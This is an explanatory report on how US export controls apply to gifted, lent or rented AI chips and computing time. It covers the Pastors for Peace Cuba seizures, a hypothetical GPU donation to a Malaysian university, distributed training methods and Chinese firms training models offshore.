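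Whether the contribution needs a licence depends on who the venture's ultimate parent is. If the parent is American, the contribution can still qualify for the exclusion, provided the cloud company reports it. If the parent is the Malaysian firm, the contribution needs a licence. If the parent is Chinese, the headquarters test applies and BIS will probably refuse a licence. An equal partnership is harder to classify because it may have no obvious ultimate parent. The cautious course would be to ask BIS before signing the agreement.

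Part 740 has an exception for temporary exports to an American company's own foreign subsidiaries and facilities, but it covers only parts, tools and test equipment for making or testing other products. Servers for training AI models do not fit that description.

| Transaction | What the recipient gives in return | Closest exception | Main obstacle for data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Money | Notified Advanced Computing or Advanced Computing Authorized | Excludes data-centre chips that meet the 3A090.a limit |
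| Gift | Nothing | Gift parcels and humanitarian donations | $800 limit for individuals; basic needs and a list of eligible goods for charities |
| Loan | The chips, at a later date | Temporary exports | The exporter usually has to keep control of the equipment |
| Contribution to a joint venture | A share in the business | Temporary exports to a company's own foreign facilities | Covers only parts, tools and test equipment for making or testing products |

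### The computers for Cuba

American officials have enforced licence requirements against people giving away computers. In early 1996, US Customs seized most of the 395 used computers that Pastors for Peace, a Minneapolis group of clergy and lay activists, was trying to send to Cuba without a licence.

The first confrontation took place in January at Otay Mesa, a border crossing near San Diego, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computers Bound for Cuba Halted*. Lucius Walker, the Baptist minister who founded the group, arrived with about 300 computers and modems in two rental trucks. He planned to fly them from Tijuana to Havana for Cuban schools, hospitals and clinics. Officials invited him to apply for a humanitarian exemption from the US embargo. "I do not need a license to do God's work," he said. After a six-hour stand-off, in which several protesters tried to run into Mexico carrying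 boxes of computers, agents seized most of the shipment.

Walker's group considered the embargo immoral and refused to apply for a licence under it. The Deseret News reported that the group wanted the computers to link Cuban health centres and improve care for patients in rural areas. Other religious organisations that sent aid to Cuba, including the United Methodist Church and the National Council of Churches, did apply for licences, according to Religion News Service (1996).

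The government objected mainly to the recipient. American law allowed some humanitarian aid to Cuba if it did not pass through the Cuban government, but Pastors for Peace intended to give the computers to a government ministry to distribute. Officials also came to doubt the group's account of where the computers were going. In March, Customs agents raided a warehouse in San Diego and seized another 390 components, bringing the total to 1,219, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Customs Seizes Computer Parts From Cuban Aid Group*. A Customs official said several boxes were addressed to an "Institute of Geophysics and Astronomy" in Havana. Walker replied that the parts in the warehouse were spares on their way to San Francisco, and that Customs had made no effort to check.

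A licence application could have settled this. The group would have had to identify the recipients, and officials would have had to decide whether they were acceptable.

Walker and several others had begun a fast in February to demand the computers' return. On 17 May, the Treasury Department agreed to release 21 of the computers, which Canadian citizens had bought in Canada. Richard Newcomb, who ran the department's sanctions office, wrote to Walker that the rest "may be licensed for export" if their only use was in a health information network run by the Pan American Health Organization, but Walker continued his fast.

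A week later the two sides reached an agreement that let each keep its position. The United Methodist Church took custody of the computers and promised that they would not go to Cuba "in the absence of a license" (Los Angeles Times, *Protesters End Fast Over Gift to Cuba*). Pastors for Peace did not have to apply for a licence. Instead, the church gave the Treasury information showing that the computers were for charitable use, and the Treasury treated this as a licence request. If the Treasury refused, the church would give the computers to American charities, which would need no export licence because the computers would stay in the country. Walker and the two remaining fasters ended their fast after 94 days.

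The group had another dispute at the border in 2005, in Hidalgo, Texas. Walker described it in Democracy Now!'s *Pastors For Peace Caravan to Cuba Stopped at U.S.-Mexican Border*. He said the group had dealt with the Treasury's sanctions office for 14 years, but now Commerce Department officers were waiting and said no computers could cross. The group sent two of its 11 vehicles ahead as a test, and the officers seized the computers in them. It then moved its remaining computers onto one vehicle and left it behind. The other vehicles crossed into Mexico early in the morning with about 150 tons of other aid.

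### What the Cuban case means for AI chips

The 1996 seizures were based mostly on the embargo, which covered most American goods because of their destination, so officials did not have to show that a second-hand office computer was powerful or had military uses. Pastors for Peace could probably have sent the same machines to a clinic in Costa Rica without difficulty. BIS still warns that even low-technology consumer goods may need a licence for an embargoed country.

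The treatment of the Canadian computers shows how much depended on the embargo. Canada had no similar embargo, and the Treasury released 21 of the machines as though they had never been on American soil. Customs had already let 23 others from Canada through at Otay Mesa. Buying H100s in Canada would not help a donor in the same way, because the EAR still apply to those chips. Sending them from Toronto to Kuala Lumpur is a reexport and needs a licence if the recipient is a Malaysian university.

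The 2005 stop looks more like export control, because Commerce officers took the computers and let the other aid through. But the destination was still Cuba, and Walker did not say what legal grounds the officers gave. The EAR have their own restrictions on Cuba, including a ban on gift parcels to organisations that the Cuban government controls, which makes the two kinds of law hard to separate in this case.

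The 1996 dispute is a limited precedent because it ended in a negotiated agreement, not a court ruling. But it shows that officials will enforce a licence requirement against a charity, even one with clergy on hunger strike, and that they may be willing to approve the gift itself. In its letter to Walker, the Treasury said that it could license the computers but objected to his sending them without asking.

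### A hundred servers for a Malaysian university

Suppose that in December 2026 an American foundation buys 100 servers, each with eight H100s, and wants to give them to a Malaysian university for research. The 800 chips have a total TPP of about 12.7 million and, at an assumed $30,000 each, are worth $24 million.

The foundation would work through the rules as follows:

1. **The item.** The H100 is well over the 3A090.a limit, so the servers fall under 4A090.a or one of the related ".z" entries. This is true of a single server as well as all 100.
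2. **The destination.** Malaysia has required a licence since 19 November 2026. The exclusion for American companies does not help, because it depends on the headquarters of the recipient, and the university's is in Malaysia.
3. **The recipient.** The foundation checks the university against the US government's lists of restricted parties and applies the headquarters test. An ordinary Malaysian university passes. A Malaysian campus of a Chinese university probably would not, and BIS would then be likely to refuse.
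4. **The use.** The foundation asks what the university will do with the servers and who else will use them. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, according to Morrison Foerster. The gift is just large enough to exceed this threshold if such companies get access to all of it.
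5. **The exceptions.** The gift is far too valuable for a gift parcel, and the foundation is not an individual. Even if it has a long record of charitable work overseas, a large AI cluster is a poor fit for the humanitarian exception.
6. **The application.** The foundation applies for a licence, naming the university and explaining the research.

BIS might well approve a research gift to an established university, but it would have reason to examine the gift closely. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion", although he praised Malaysian officials for tightening their own controls. He wanted the United States to help Malaysia identify the real owners of its many new data-centre companies. A public university with an existing computing department would be easier to check than a new company.

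Whether the gift needs a licence depends on when it is made. In October 2026 the foundation could have made the same gift without one, as long as the university had no Chinese parent and the foundation knew of no prohibited use. BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and the gift would have fitted within that rule's yearly allowance for small buyers anyway.

Now suppose that BIS grants the licence, and three years later the university buys newer chips and wants to pass the old servers on. If the rules are still the same, the university has to do what the foundation did, although it is not American and may never have dealt with BIS. The answer depends on who gets the servers:

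- Another Malaysian university would be a new end user. This is an in-country transfer and needs a licence, even if the two campuses share a car park.
- The Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company could receive them without a licence under the exclusion for American companies. The university would have to report the transfer.
- A Japanese university could probably receive them without a new licence, because Japan is not one of the restricted destinations. This would be a reexport, and the university would need to check that the original licence did not forbid it. It might also need permission from Malaysia.
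- A Chinese company's office in Kuala Lumpur would meet the headquarters test. The university would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

The university could also need a licence if it kept the servers but began providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, because that change of use would count as a transfer under the November rule. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original export. If the university had already given the servers to another institution, that institution would be responsible for getting the licence.

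The foundation would not normally be responsible for a later transfer it had no reason to expect. It could be responsible if it knew from the start that the servers were going on to someone else, because it would then have named the wrong recipient in its application. Giving the servers away would not protect it from a fine, because the fixed civil penalty of about $370,000 would apply even if officials valued the gift at zero.

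A careful foundation would put the restrictions in the gift agreement and keep a list of the servers' serial numbers. Otherwise, the university's staff might get rid of the servers three years later without knowing that they were still subject to American law.

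## Could donated GPUs end up in an offshore training cluster?

Donated GPUs could end up in an offshore training cluster, since they would work as well there as at a university and donors rarely check on hardware after giving it away. Some chips that companies sold have reached users barred by the export rules. But the published accounts of the main hardware gifts include no case of a donated chip ending up in a training cluster the donor hadn't intended it for.

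This absence of reports is weak evidence, because donors and recipients write most of the accounts and nobody routinely checks where donated GPUs are years later. The gifts themselves are better evidence, since most donated hardware is old or comes in very small amounts, and the largest recent gifts are computing time, which leaves the chips where they were.

### Hardware that donors have sent abroad

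The best-documented donation across borders is that of a retired supercomputer, Ranger. It was the most powerful open academic supercomputer in the world when the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) switched it on in 2008. After retiring it in 2013, TACC sent 20 racks to South Africa, 16 to Tanzania and four to Botswana, according to its *International Partners*. TACC began sending parts of a later machine, Stampede, in 2018, according to its *Legacy Computing Program*.

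South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC) passes such hardware on to universities and research institutes through its HPC Ecosystems Project. According to the South African news site MyBroadband, project leader Bryan Johnston said the project set up 35 entry-level systems in 11 African countries in its first decade. CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline* reports that students at the University of the Witwatersrand received retired servers for AI and other heavy computing. So donated computers sometimes move on from their first recipient, but in this case everyone involved intended the transfers and said so publicly.

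These machines would be of little use for training a modern model. CHPC lists Stampede's peak speed as a little over 9,000 trillion operations a second. Supercomputer speeds normally refer to 64-bit numbers, so Stampede's 6,400 nodes together had a TPP of roughly 600,000, equivalent to about 40 H100s, or five modern servers. Each of Stampede's Intel coprocessors had a TPP of about 70, far below 1,600, the lowest score at which the chip controls apply.

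Nvidia gives away newer hardware, but only a few units at a time. It describes its hardware grants as a partnership with academic institutions around the world. In a round for simulation research, each successful applicant could receive up to eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs (Vanderbilt University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program*). A round for AI agents and related software offered up to two DGX Spark desktop computers (CTTC's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program*).

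Going by Nvidia's advertised speeds, an RTX PRO 6000 has a TPP of about 8,000, so eight of them have about the same total TPP as four H100s. Each card is still above the limit of 4,800, so Nvidia would need a licence to send the server version to a professor in Kuala Lumpur, even though the whole grant would fit in one machine.

For projects that train AI models, Vanderbilt University lists only an award of up to 30,000 hours on H100s, not hardware. The researcher can use no more than eight GPUs at once, and unused hours expire after six months. Eight H100s running continuously would use up the hours in about five months. At peak speed, they would do 2 × 10^23 operations in that time, about 0.2% of the 10^26 threshold for a controlled model in the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

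In July 2026, Nvidia donated a much more powerful system, a DGX GB300, to the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school*). A full rack of this type has 72 GPUs. The donated system stayed in the United States, so it was not an export.

### Gifts of computing time

The largest recent donors have given computing time on chips that a cloud company keeps. In May 2026 the foundation of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and his wife Lori bought $108.3 million of computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave and donated it to universities and other non-profit institutes, according to Inshorts' *Nvidia CEO buys $108 mn of AI computing, donates it to researchers*. In October Nvidia promised AI safety research in Britain $50 million of computing power a year for five years. Researchers will use it through Nvidia cloud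 services based there (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*).

Open Athena, an American non-profit whose Marin project develops AI models in public, began training a large model in August 2026 with the Huang foundation's support. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, or weights, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. The training data is 18 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token, so the whole run would take about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

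Marin's earlier models ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Google had also made available for free. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team had to move its software from TPUs to Nvidia GPUs at CoreWeave. Open Athena never had to house, power or insure a GPU. Such practical considerations probably explain much of the preference for donating access to chips rather than the chips themselves. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a university that accepted 100 of these servers would need about a megawatt of power, not counting cooling.

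The recipient of computing time also can't pass the chips on. It could share its account, which raises the separate legal question of remote access, but the cloud company can see how much the account is using and close it. In Marin's case, Open Athena shows the run's progress on a public dashboard, so anyone can see what the donated chips are doing.

### The records that sales and gifts leave

A company that sells a GPU server usually has an order, an invoice and a bank transfer, and the bank will have made its own checks on the payer. The seller has probably screened the customer carefully, since it could be fined twice the value of the sale for a mistake. After delivery, a customer generally has to give a serial number and a shipping address to get a failed GPU replaced under warranty. The sales contract may also restrict resale. A dishonest buyer can get around these controls, for example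 by paying through a shell company, but an investigator still has several records to compare.

A gift has no payment to trace and often no long support contract. But donors tend to ask what the hardware is for, which sellers have less reason to do. NVIDIA (2026) gives its academic grants to named researchers chosen by a panel, with terms and conditions attached. An American private foundation must list its grants in a public tax return. If it gives to a foreign organisation, it generally has to establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity or check how the recipient uses the grant. Researchers also thank their donors in published papers.

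Most of these records concern the first recipient. American exporters must report licensed shipments to the US government whatever their value, so a licensed gift appears in the same official database as a sale. A later transfer between two Malaysian universities produces no such report, even if it needs a licence. A sale between them will produce an invoice, but a gift may be recorded only in an equipment register, and institutions tend to pay less attention to computers they have written off.

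The EAR require parties to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, even when no money changes hands. This does not help much with the most likely mistake, because a university that doesn't realise it is making a controlled transfer won't know to keep records.

The South African project shows that a careful organisation can keep better track of donated hardware. Johnston (2024) published a table of the project's sites by phase and by the machine that supplied their parts, with five sites using parts from Ranger by 2016 and 11 by 2018. Readers could therefore find out what had become of Ranger's racks more than a decade after they left Austin, Texas.

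### Who is responsible for a later transfer

Whoever makes a transfer is responsible for getting the licence, so a Malaysian university that gives its donated H100s to a local company can break the law without knowing about the rule. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed transfer even if the university acted in good faith, though it would probably treat an honest mistake more leniently. Prosecutors can win a criminal case only if they show that the violation was wilful.

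Knowledge matters more for parties that did not make the transfer themselves. The local company would be liable if it took the servers knowing that the university had no licence to hand them over. The foundation's liability depends on what it knew when it made the gift, and officials can infer that it knew if it deliberately avoided finding out.

Suppose the university asks for 100 servers but has enough power for only 20. If the foundation notices this and doesn't ask where the other 80 will go, it could not safely plead ignorance later. But if the university had a suitable building and a sensible research plan, and decided three years later to give the servers away, the foundation would have seen no warning signs when it made the donation.

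The same principle applies if a university keeps the servers but starts selling computing time. The university is then responsible for knowing who its customers are. The control on data centres that serve Chinese companies depends on what the holder of the chips knows, so a donor who has had no contact with the university since delivery is unlikely to be at fault.

### One per cent of a large cluster

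The 800 donated H100s in the Malaysian example are a generous gift by the standards of charities, but they are a small fraction of a large commercial cluster. Nvidia's B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, or about 2.3 times that of an H100. The gift can then be compared with a cluster of 36,000 B200s, the size of one in Malaysia:

- **The gift:** about 12.7 million TPP
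- **The cluster:** 36,000 × 36,000 = about 1.3 billion TPP
- **The gift as a share of the cluster:** 12.7 million ÷ 1.3 billion = about 1%

At peak speed, the cluster could do 10^26 operations in about a week, while the donated chips would need two years. To match the cluster, about 100 foundations would have to make gifts of the same size, worth roughly $2.5 billion in total. Nvidia's hardware grants are even smaller, so about 20,000 researchers would each have to hand over all eight of their GPUs.

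A gift of 800 H100s would add little to the largest clusters, but it is enough to train a substantial model. At a realistic 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, the chips could do all the operations planned for the Marin run in about three months. BIS therefore has good reason to ask who will use a gift of this size.

The biggest gifts of computing time would also have been modest if the donors had given chips instead. At an assumed $30,000 per H100, the Huang foundation's $108.3 million would buy about 3,600 chips, with around 4% of the computing power of the 36,000 B200s. Nvidia's $250 million for British research would buy about 8,300 chips, with 10% of that computing power.

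States and large companies can move far more chips. The largest data centres have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The cluster's 36,000 B200s are equivalent to about 82,000 H100s. A company that replaced just over a quarter of the chips at one of those data centres would therefore have enough old chips to match the cluster. It might sell them, put them into a joint venture or send them to a subsidiary abroad.

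Governments also provide computing power on a scale that few charities can match. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. If officials have time to investigate only one transfer, they should usually choose the company or ministry replacing a whole cluster over the charity giving away a few racks.

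### Can scattered chips work together?

Small gifts of GPUs would matter more if the recipients could combine them into one training cluster without moving any chips. This is very hard with ordinary training because the chips must exchange results at every step. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years over home internet connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits a second. The run would need 235,000 exchanges, and each would take about eight days.

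Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method in 2023 that needs far fewer exchanges. They called it DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. One round works like this:

1. All the sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps. Site m finishes with slightly different weights, θ_m.
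3. The site works out how far its weights have moved, Δ_m = θ − θ_m, and shares the result.
4. The system averages these differences over all M sites: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. It uses the average to update θ, and every site starts the next round from the new weights.

The simplest way to do the last step is to subtract Δ from θ, which is the same as averaging the sites' weights. DiLoCo gets better results by adding momentum, which carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds. If the sites' updates keep pointing in the same direction, the model moves further that way.

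With H set at 500, the sites exchange results 500 times less often than in ordinary training. But their models drift apart between exchanges, so the average is not quite what the sites would have learned together. Epoch AI reports that the loss of performance is small even at 500 steps. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, caution that most studies have focused on how well models predict text, and less on how they perform on benchmarks after further training.

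Developers have used DiLoCo and related methods in several public runs and tests. In the table, "time spent computing" is the share of the run the chips spent training rather than waiting for an exchange.

| Run | Model size | Chips | Connection | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | Internet | 82% of time spent computing |
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | 160 A800s | Simulated slow network | 357 times as fast as ordinary training on the same network |
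| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 160 B200s at most | Internet | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Google TPUs in four US regions | Links between data centres | Over 20 times as fast as conventional methods |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 A100s | Internet | About 65% of single-site speed |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these as a finished model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who could join and leave freely. Up to 20 contributed to each round, and each was expected to have at least eight B200s. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and saved the rest for later rounds, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller.

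The reported connection speeds are hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at the stated limit of 110 megabits a second would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 megabits a second would take another ten. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU rather than each participant.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained at a single site on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the result is good for the training method, but the model isn't competitive by 2026 standards. 160 B200s have less than half the computing power of the 800 H100s in the Malaysian gift. A university that received all 800 in one building could train a similar model faster and much more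 easily.

Orion-100B used a different method because DiLoCo requires each site to have enough memory for the whole model. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, the developers divided the model into 16 stages, with one A100 for each, and ran three copies on GPUs in five American data centres. The GPUs had to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, so the developers compressed these by a factor of 64. Orion is the only run in the table compared directly with a single site, and 65% is good for chips that far apart.

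But the developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At the reported speed of 9,000 tokens a second, the system would need about three and a half years to process a trillion tokens. Orion shows that the parts work together at this size, but it did not produce a useful model.

In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 160 A800s, which Nvidia had designed for China, and slowed the network between them to 1 gigabit a second to imitate distant sites. The reported 357-fold speed-up over ordinary training mainly reflects how badly ordinary training runs on such a network. If their figure of 3,728 tokens a second covers all 160 GPUs, the chips ran at about 5% of their peak speed, while a well-run cluster at a single site often reaches 30% to 50%.

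The model also made worse predictions. After 4,000 steps, its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. This difference, which Qi and colleagues call negligible, means that the model gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability on average.

Google's results are stronger, though it used better connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In this version of the method, a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, without waiting for the rest. This is mainly meant to keep a run going when chips fail.

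The method also lets developers mix old and new chips, which would be useful to anyone pooling donated hardware. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) combined two generations of TPUs whose speeds differed by 18%, and artificially added a further 10% variation. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained with every group of chips waiting for the slowest. In the team's larger tests, with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters, the results matched those of standard training.

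Nobody has shown that this holds for hundreds of sites. Drawing on an earlier study of DiLoCo, Epoch AI says that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. It extends this trend to get a sixfold penalty at 10,000 sites, and the same trend would give a penalty of about 2.5-fold at 100. A hundred universities with 800 H100s each would have 80,000 chips but get the results of about 33,000 in one place. The Google team's findings suggest that the penalty may be lower for large models, so this estimate could be too pessimistic.

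The universities would also have to agree on one model, run the same software and give up their own research for months. Epoch AI thinks that connection speeds are less of an obstacle than finding enough chips. In December 2025 it estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about a thousandth the size of the largest centralised ones. The internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble that many chips.

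Companies that already own several large data centres don't have this difficulty, and they can pay for fast links between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Even these companies will probably build bigger single sites first, because keeping the chips together is easier.

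## Is renting or giving away computing time an export?

Before November 2026, providing computing time was almost never an export under American law, whether the customer paid for it or got it free. BIS has held since 2009 that a company providing computing capacity exports nothing, because it does not send the user any hardware, software or technology. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy an H100 anywhere in the world could therefore rent one in Malaysia without a licence.

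The November 2026 rule restricts large rentals to Chinese companies by controlling the chips that data centres use for them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by Wiley's lawyers, points out that BIS narrowed its older position but did not abandon it. That position still applies to small rentals and to most gifts of computing time.

### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

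In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* reprints the opening of the Wall Street Journal's report on the trip. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. They fed the data into the servers and planned to train an AI model there and take it home.

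Flying with the data made practical sense. Uploading 80 terabytes would take about ten weeks over a steady connection of 100 megabits a second, or a week at 1 gigabit a second.

If each server had the usual eight GPUs, the company had rented about 2,400. That many H100s could do 10^26 operations in about eight months at their peak 8-bit speed, or about 16 months at peak 16-bit speed. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for each chip, renting them for three months would cost about $13 million, while buying them at $30,000 each would cost $72 million. A company with a single model to train might well rent even if it were allowed to buy the chips.

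An offshore training run usually goes like this:

1. The customer opens an account with the data centre's operator and reserves a number of servers.
2. It sends its training data there, over a network or in a suitcase.
3. Its engineers install their software and start the run. They can do this from another country.
4. The chips train the model. Every so often, the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a breakdown does not destroy weeks of work.
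5. The customer downloads the finished weights and gives up the servers.

The weights are small compared with the data. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it would fit easily on one of the engineers' drives and download in less than 20 minutes at 1 gigabit a second.

The chips cross a border only once, when the data centre's owner imports them. In March 2025, a company without a Chinese parent could usually import H100s into Malaysia without a licence. Everything after that involved the customer's own data and model. BIS had announced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models but never enforced it.

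American officials had anticipated this. "This was something we were consistently concerned about," said Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden. People in the industry said smuggling chips into China had become harder, which gave Chinese companies another reason to take their data to chips abroad.

### What BIS decided in 2009

The legal position comes from an advisory opinion, a letter in which BIS applies its rules to facts described by the person asking. In October 2008, someone asked how the EAR applied to companies that let customers use computers over the internet to store data or run programs. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was a service, and that the EAR did not cover it because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

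The opinion still left providers with some obligations. Sending controlled software to a customer would be an export, as would sharing unpublished manuals or technical advice on how to use the system. A separate rule, § 744.6, required Americans to have a licence before knowingly providing services that directly assisted missile programmes in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons programmes anywhere. BIS said this rule applied to computing services even though the EAR did not otherwise cover them. Providers could also need permission from the Treasury under American sanctions.

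Providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality because, BIS reasoned, the service was outside the EAR. The weapons rule could make the customer's location relevant, but only if the provider knew that the customer would be involved in missile work.

The enquirer also asked who was responsible for exporting the results. BIS answered that the provider was not normally the exporter, because the user got the main benefit of any data it took out of the system. The EAR defined an exporter as someone in the United States, so the user couldn't be the exporter either, and the results apparently had no exporter.

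One part of the opinion fits poorly with how large models are now trained. In 2009, BIS already let companies send some computers abroad under a licence exception only if they kept nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, including over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to cloud systems that drew on many machines at once, where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. A company that trains a large model today usually reserves particular servers for weeks, so the operator knows which customer has which machines.

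BIS repeated its main conclusion in 2014, when another enquirer asked about online shops whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) explained that a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, which might export technology but does not export software. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) wrote that this opinion, the third on cloud services, completed BIS's explanation of how companies could provide computing and storage across borders without needing export authorisation.

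The 2009 opinion was a sensible reading of the rules. Someone in Brazil who checks email on a server in Virginia is using American computing capacity, and BIS could hardly license every such user. But the same reasoning applies equally to someone using 36,000 GPUs. The chip controls exist to limit how much computing power a rival can use to train AI models, while BIS considered only what the provider sent to the customer.

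The opinion was also easier to change than a statute, because BIS could revise its own interpretation. BIS warned in the letter that different facts might lead to different obligations.

### Military and weapons uses

BIS partly revised it in May 2025, as it was abandoning the Diffusion Rule. In a two-page policy statement, BIS (2025) said that training AI models on advanced chips could help China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It listed three activities that might need a licence:

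- sending advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies with headquarters in those countries
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a cloud provider already has, so that they train such models
- supporting or working on such training, if the person doing so is American

The sentence introducing this list requires a licence only if the party involved has "knowledge" that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose, a condition the individual entries omit. Together, these passages did not restrict ordinary commercial training. An American engineer could help ByteDance train a chatbot in Malaysia, but would need a licence if she knew the model was for Chinese military intelligence.

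The condition is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A model that summarises business reports can also summarise intercepted messages, and its developer may not know who will use it. BIS reminded companies that they could not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier warned in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that the statement put cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers might be training such models. BIS might therefore find it easier to argue that a provider knew.

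BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on its Entity List for training these models, even if they broke no rules. Exporters generally need a licence to send controlled American goods to a company on that list. Being listed could therefore be worse than a fine for a data-centre operator that needs new GPUs every few years.

The second activity on the list was the largest departure from the 2009 opinion. BIS suggested that a data centre could make an in-country transfer by starting to train a military model on a chip, even if the chip stayed in place and kept the same owner. BIS applied this idea much more widely in its November 2026 rule on data centres. The 2025 statement covered only training models, and did not discuss customers who rented chips to run models they had already trained.

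### Alibaba, ByteDance and the Malaysian cluster

Some of China's largest technology companies regularly train their models offshore. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models at least partly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which summarises a Financial Times report. They leased the computing power from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia. Operators in Singapore said demand from Chinese companies had grown since April 2025, when the United States tightened its restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

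After training a model abroad, the companies could run it in China on chips from Huawei and other local suppliers. This is convenient because answering each user takes far fewer chips than training the model. But Chinese law bars private data from leaving the country, so a company that wants to refine its model with data from Chinese users has to do so in China.

In March 2026, The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* reported that ByteDance planned to use a cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for research and development. Aolani Cloud would own and operate the cluster. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, or roughly $70,000 per GPU including the rest of the equipment. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025.

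This account is an AI-written summary of reporting by Tom's Hardware, so it warrants some caution. Its figures for the cluster are consistent, since 500 racks of 72 GPUs each would make 36,000. But according to the summary, American authorities had confirmed the deal was legal, and the only statements it includes are from Nvidia. Nvidia said that ByteDance could use such a cluster if the owner had built it in compliance with the export controls, and that Nvidia vetted all its cloud partners before they could receive products.

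Nvidia had a strong legal argument in March 2026. ByteDance was not on the Entity List, and the headquarters test applied to whoever received the chips. The table shows how much depended on ownership, assuming the model had no military or weapons use and Aolani had no Chinese parent.

| Arrangement for 36,000 B200s | Who receives the chips | Licence needed in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance installs them in Beijing | ByteDance | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
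| ByteDance's subsidiary installs them in its own Malaysian data centre | ByteDance's subsidiary | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
| Aolani installs them in Malaysia and leases them to ByteDance | Aolani | No |

ByteDance's engineers would have got about the same computing power from all three arrangements. If the 300 servers in the hard-drive case contained H100s, this cluster would have had about 34 times their computing power. It would be more than 100 times the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule, so exporting the same chips for the same purpose now requires a licence.

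### Gifts of computing time

A gift of computing time has the same legal status as a rental. The 2009 opinion concerns what the provider sends the user, which is the same whether or not the user pays. A donor therefore needs a licence to give 800 H100s to a university in Saudi Arabia, but not to give the university time on 800 H100s in Texas.

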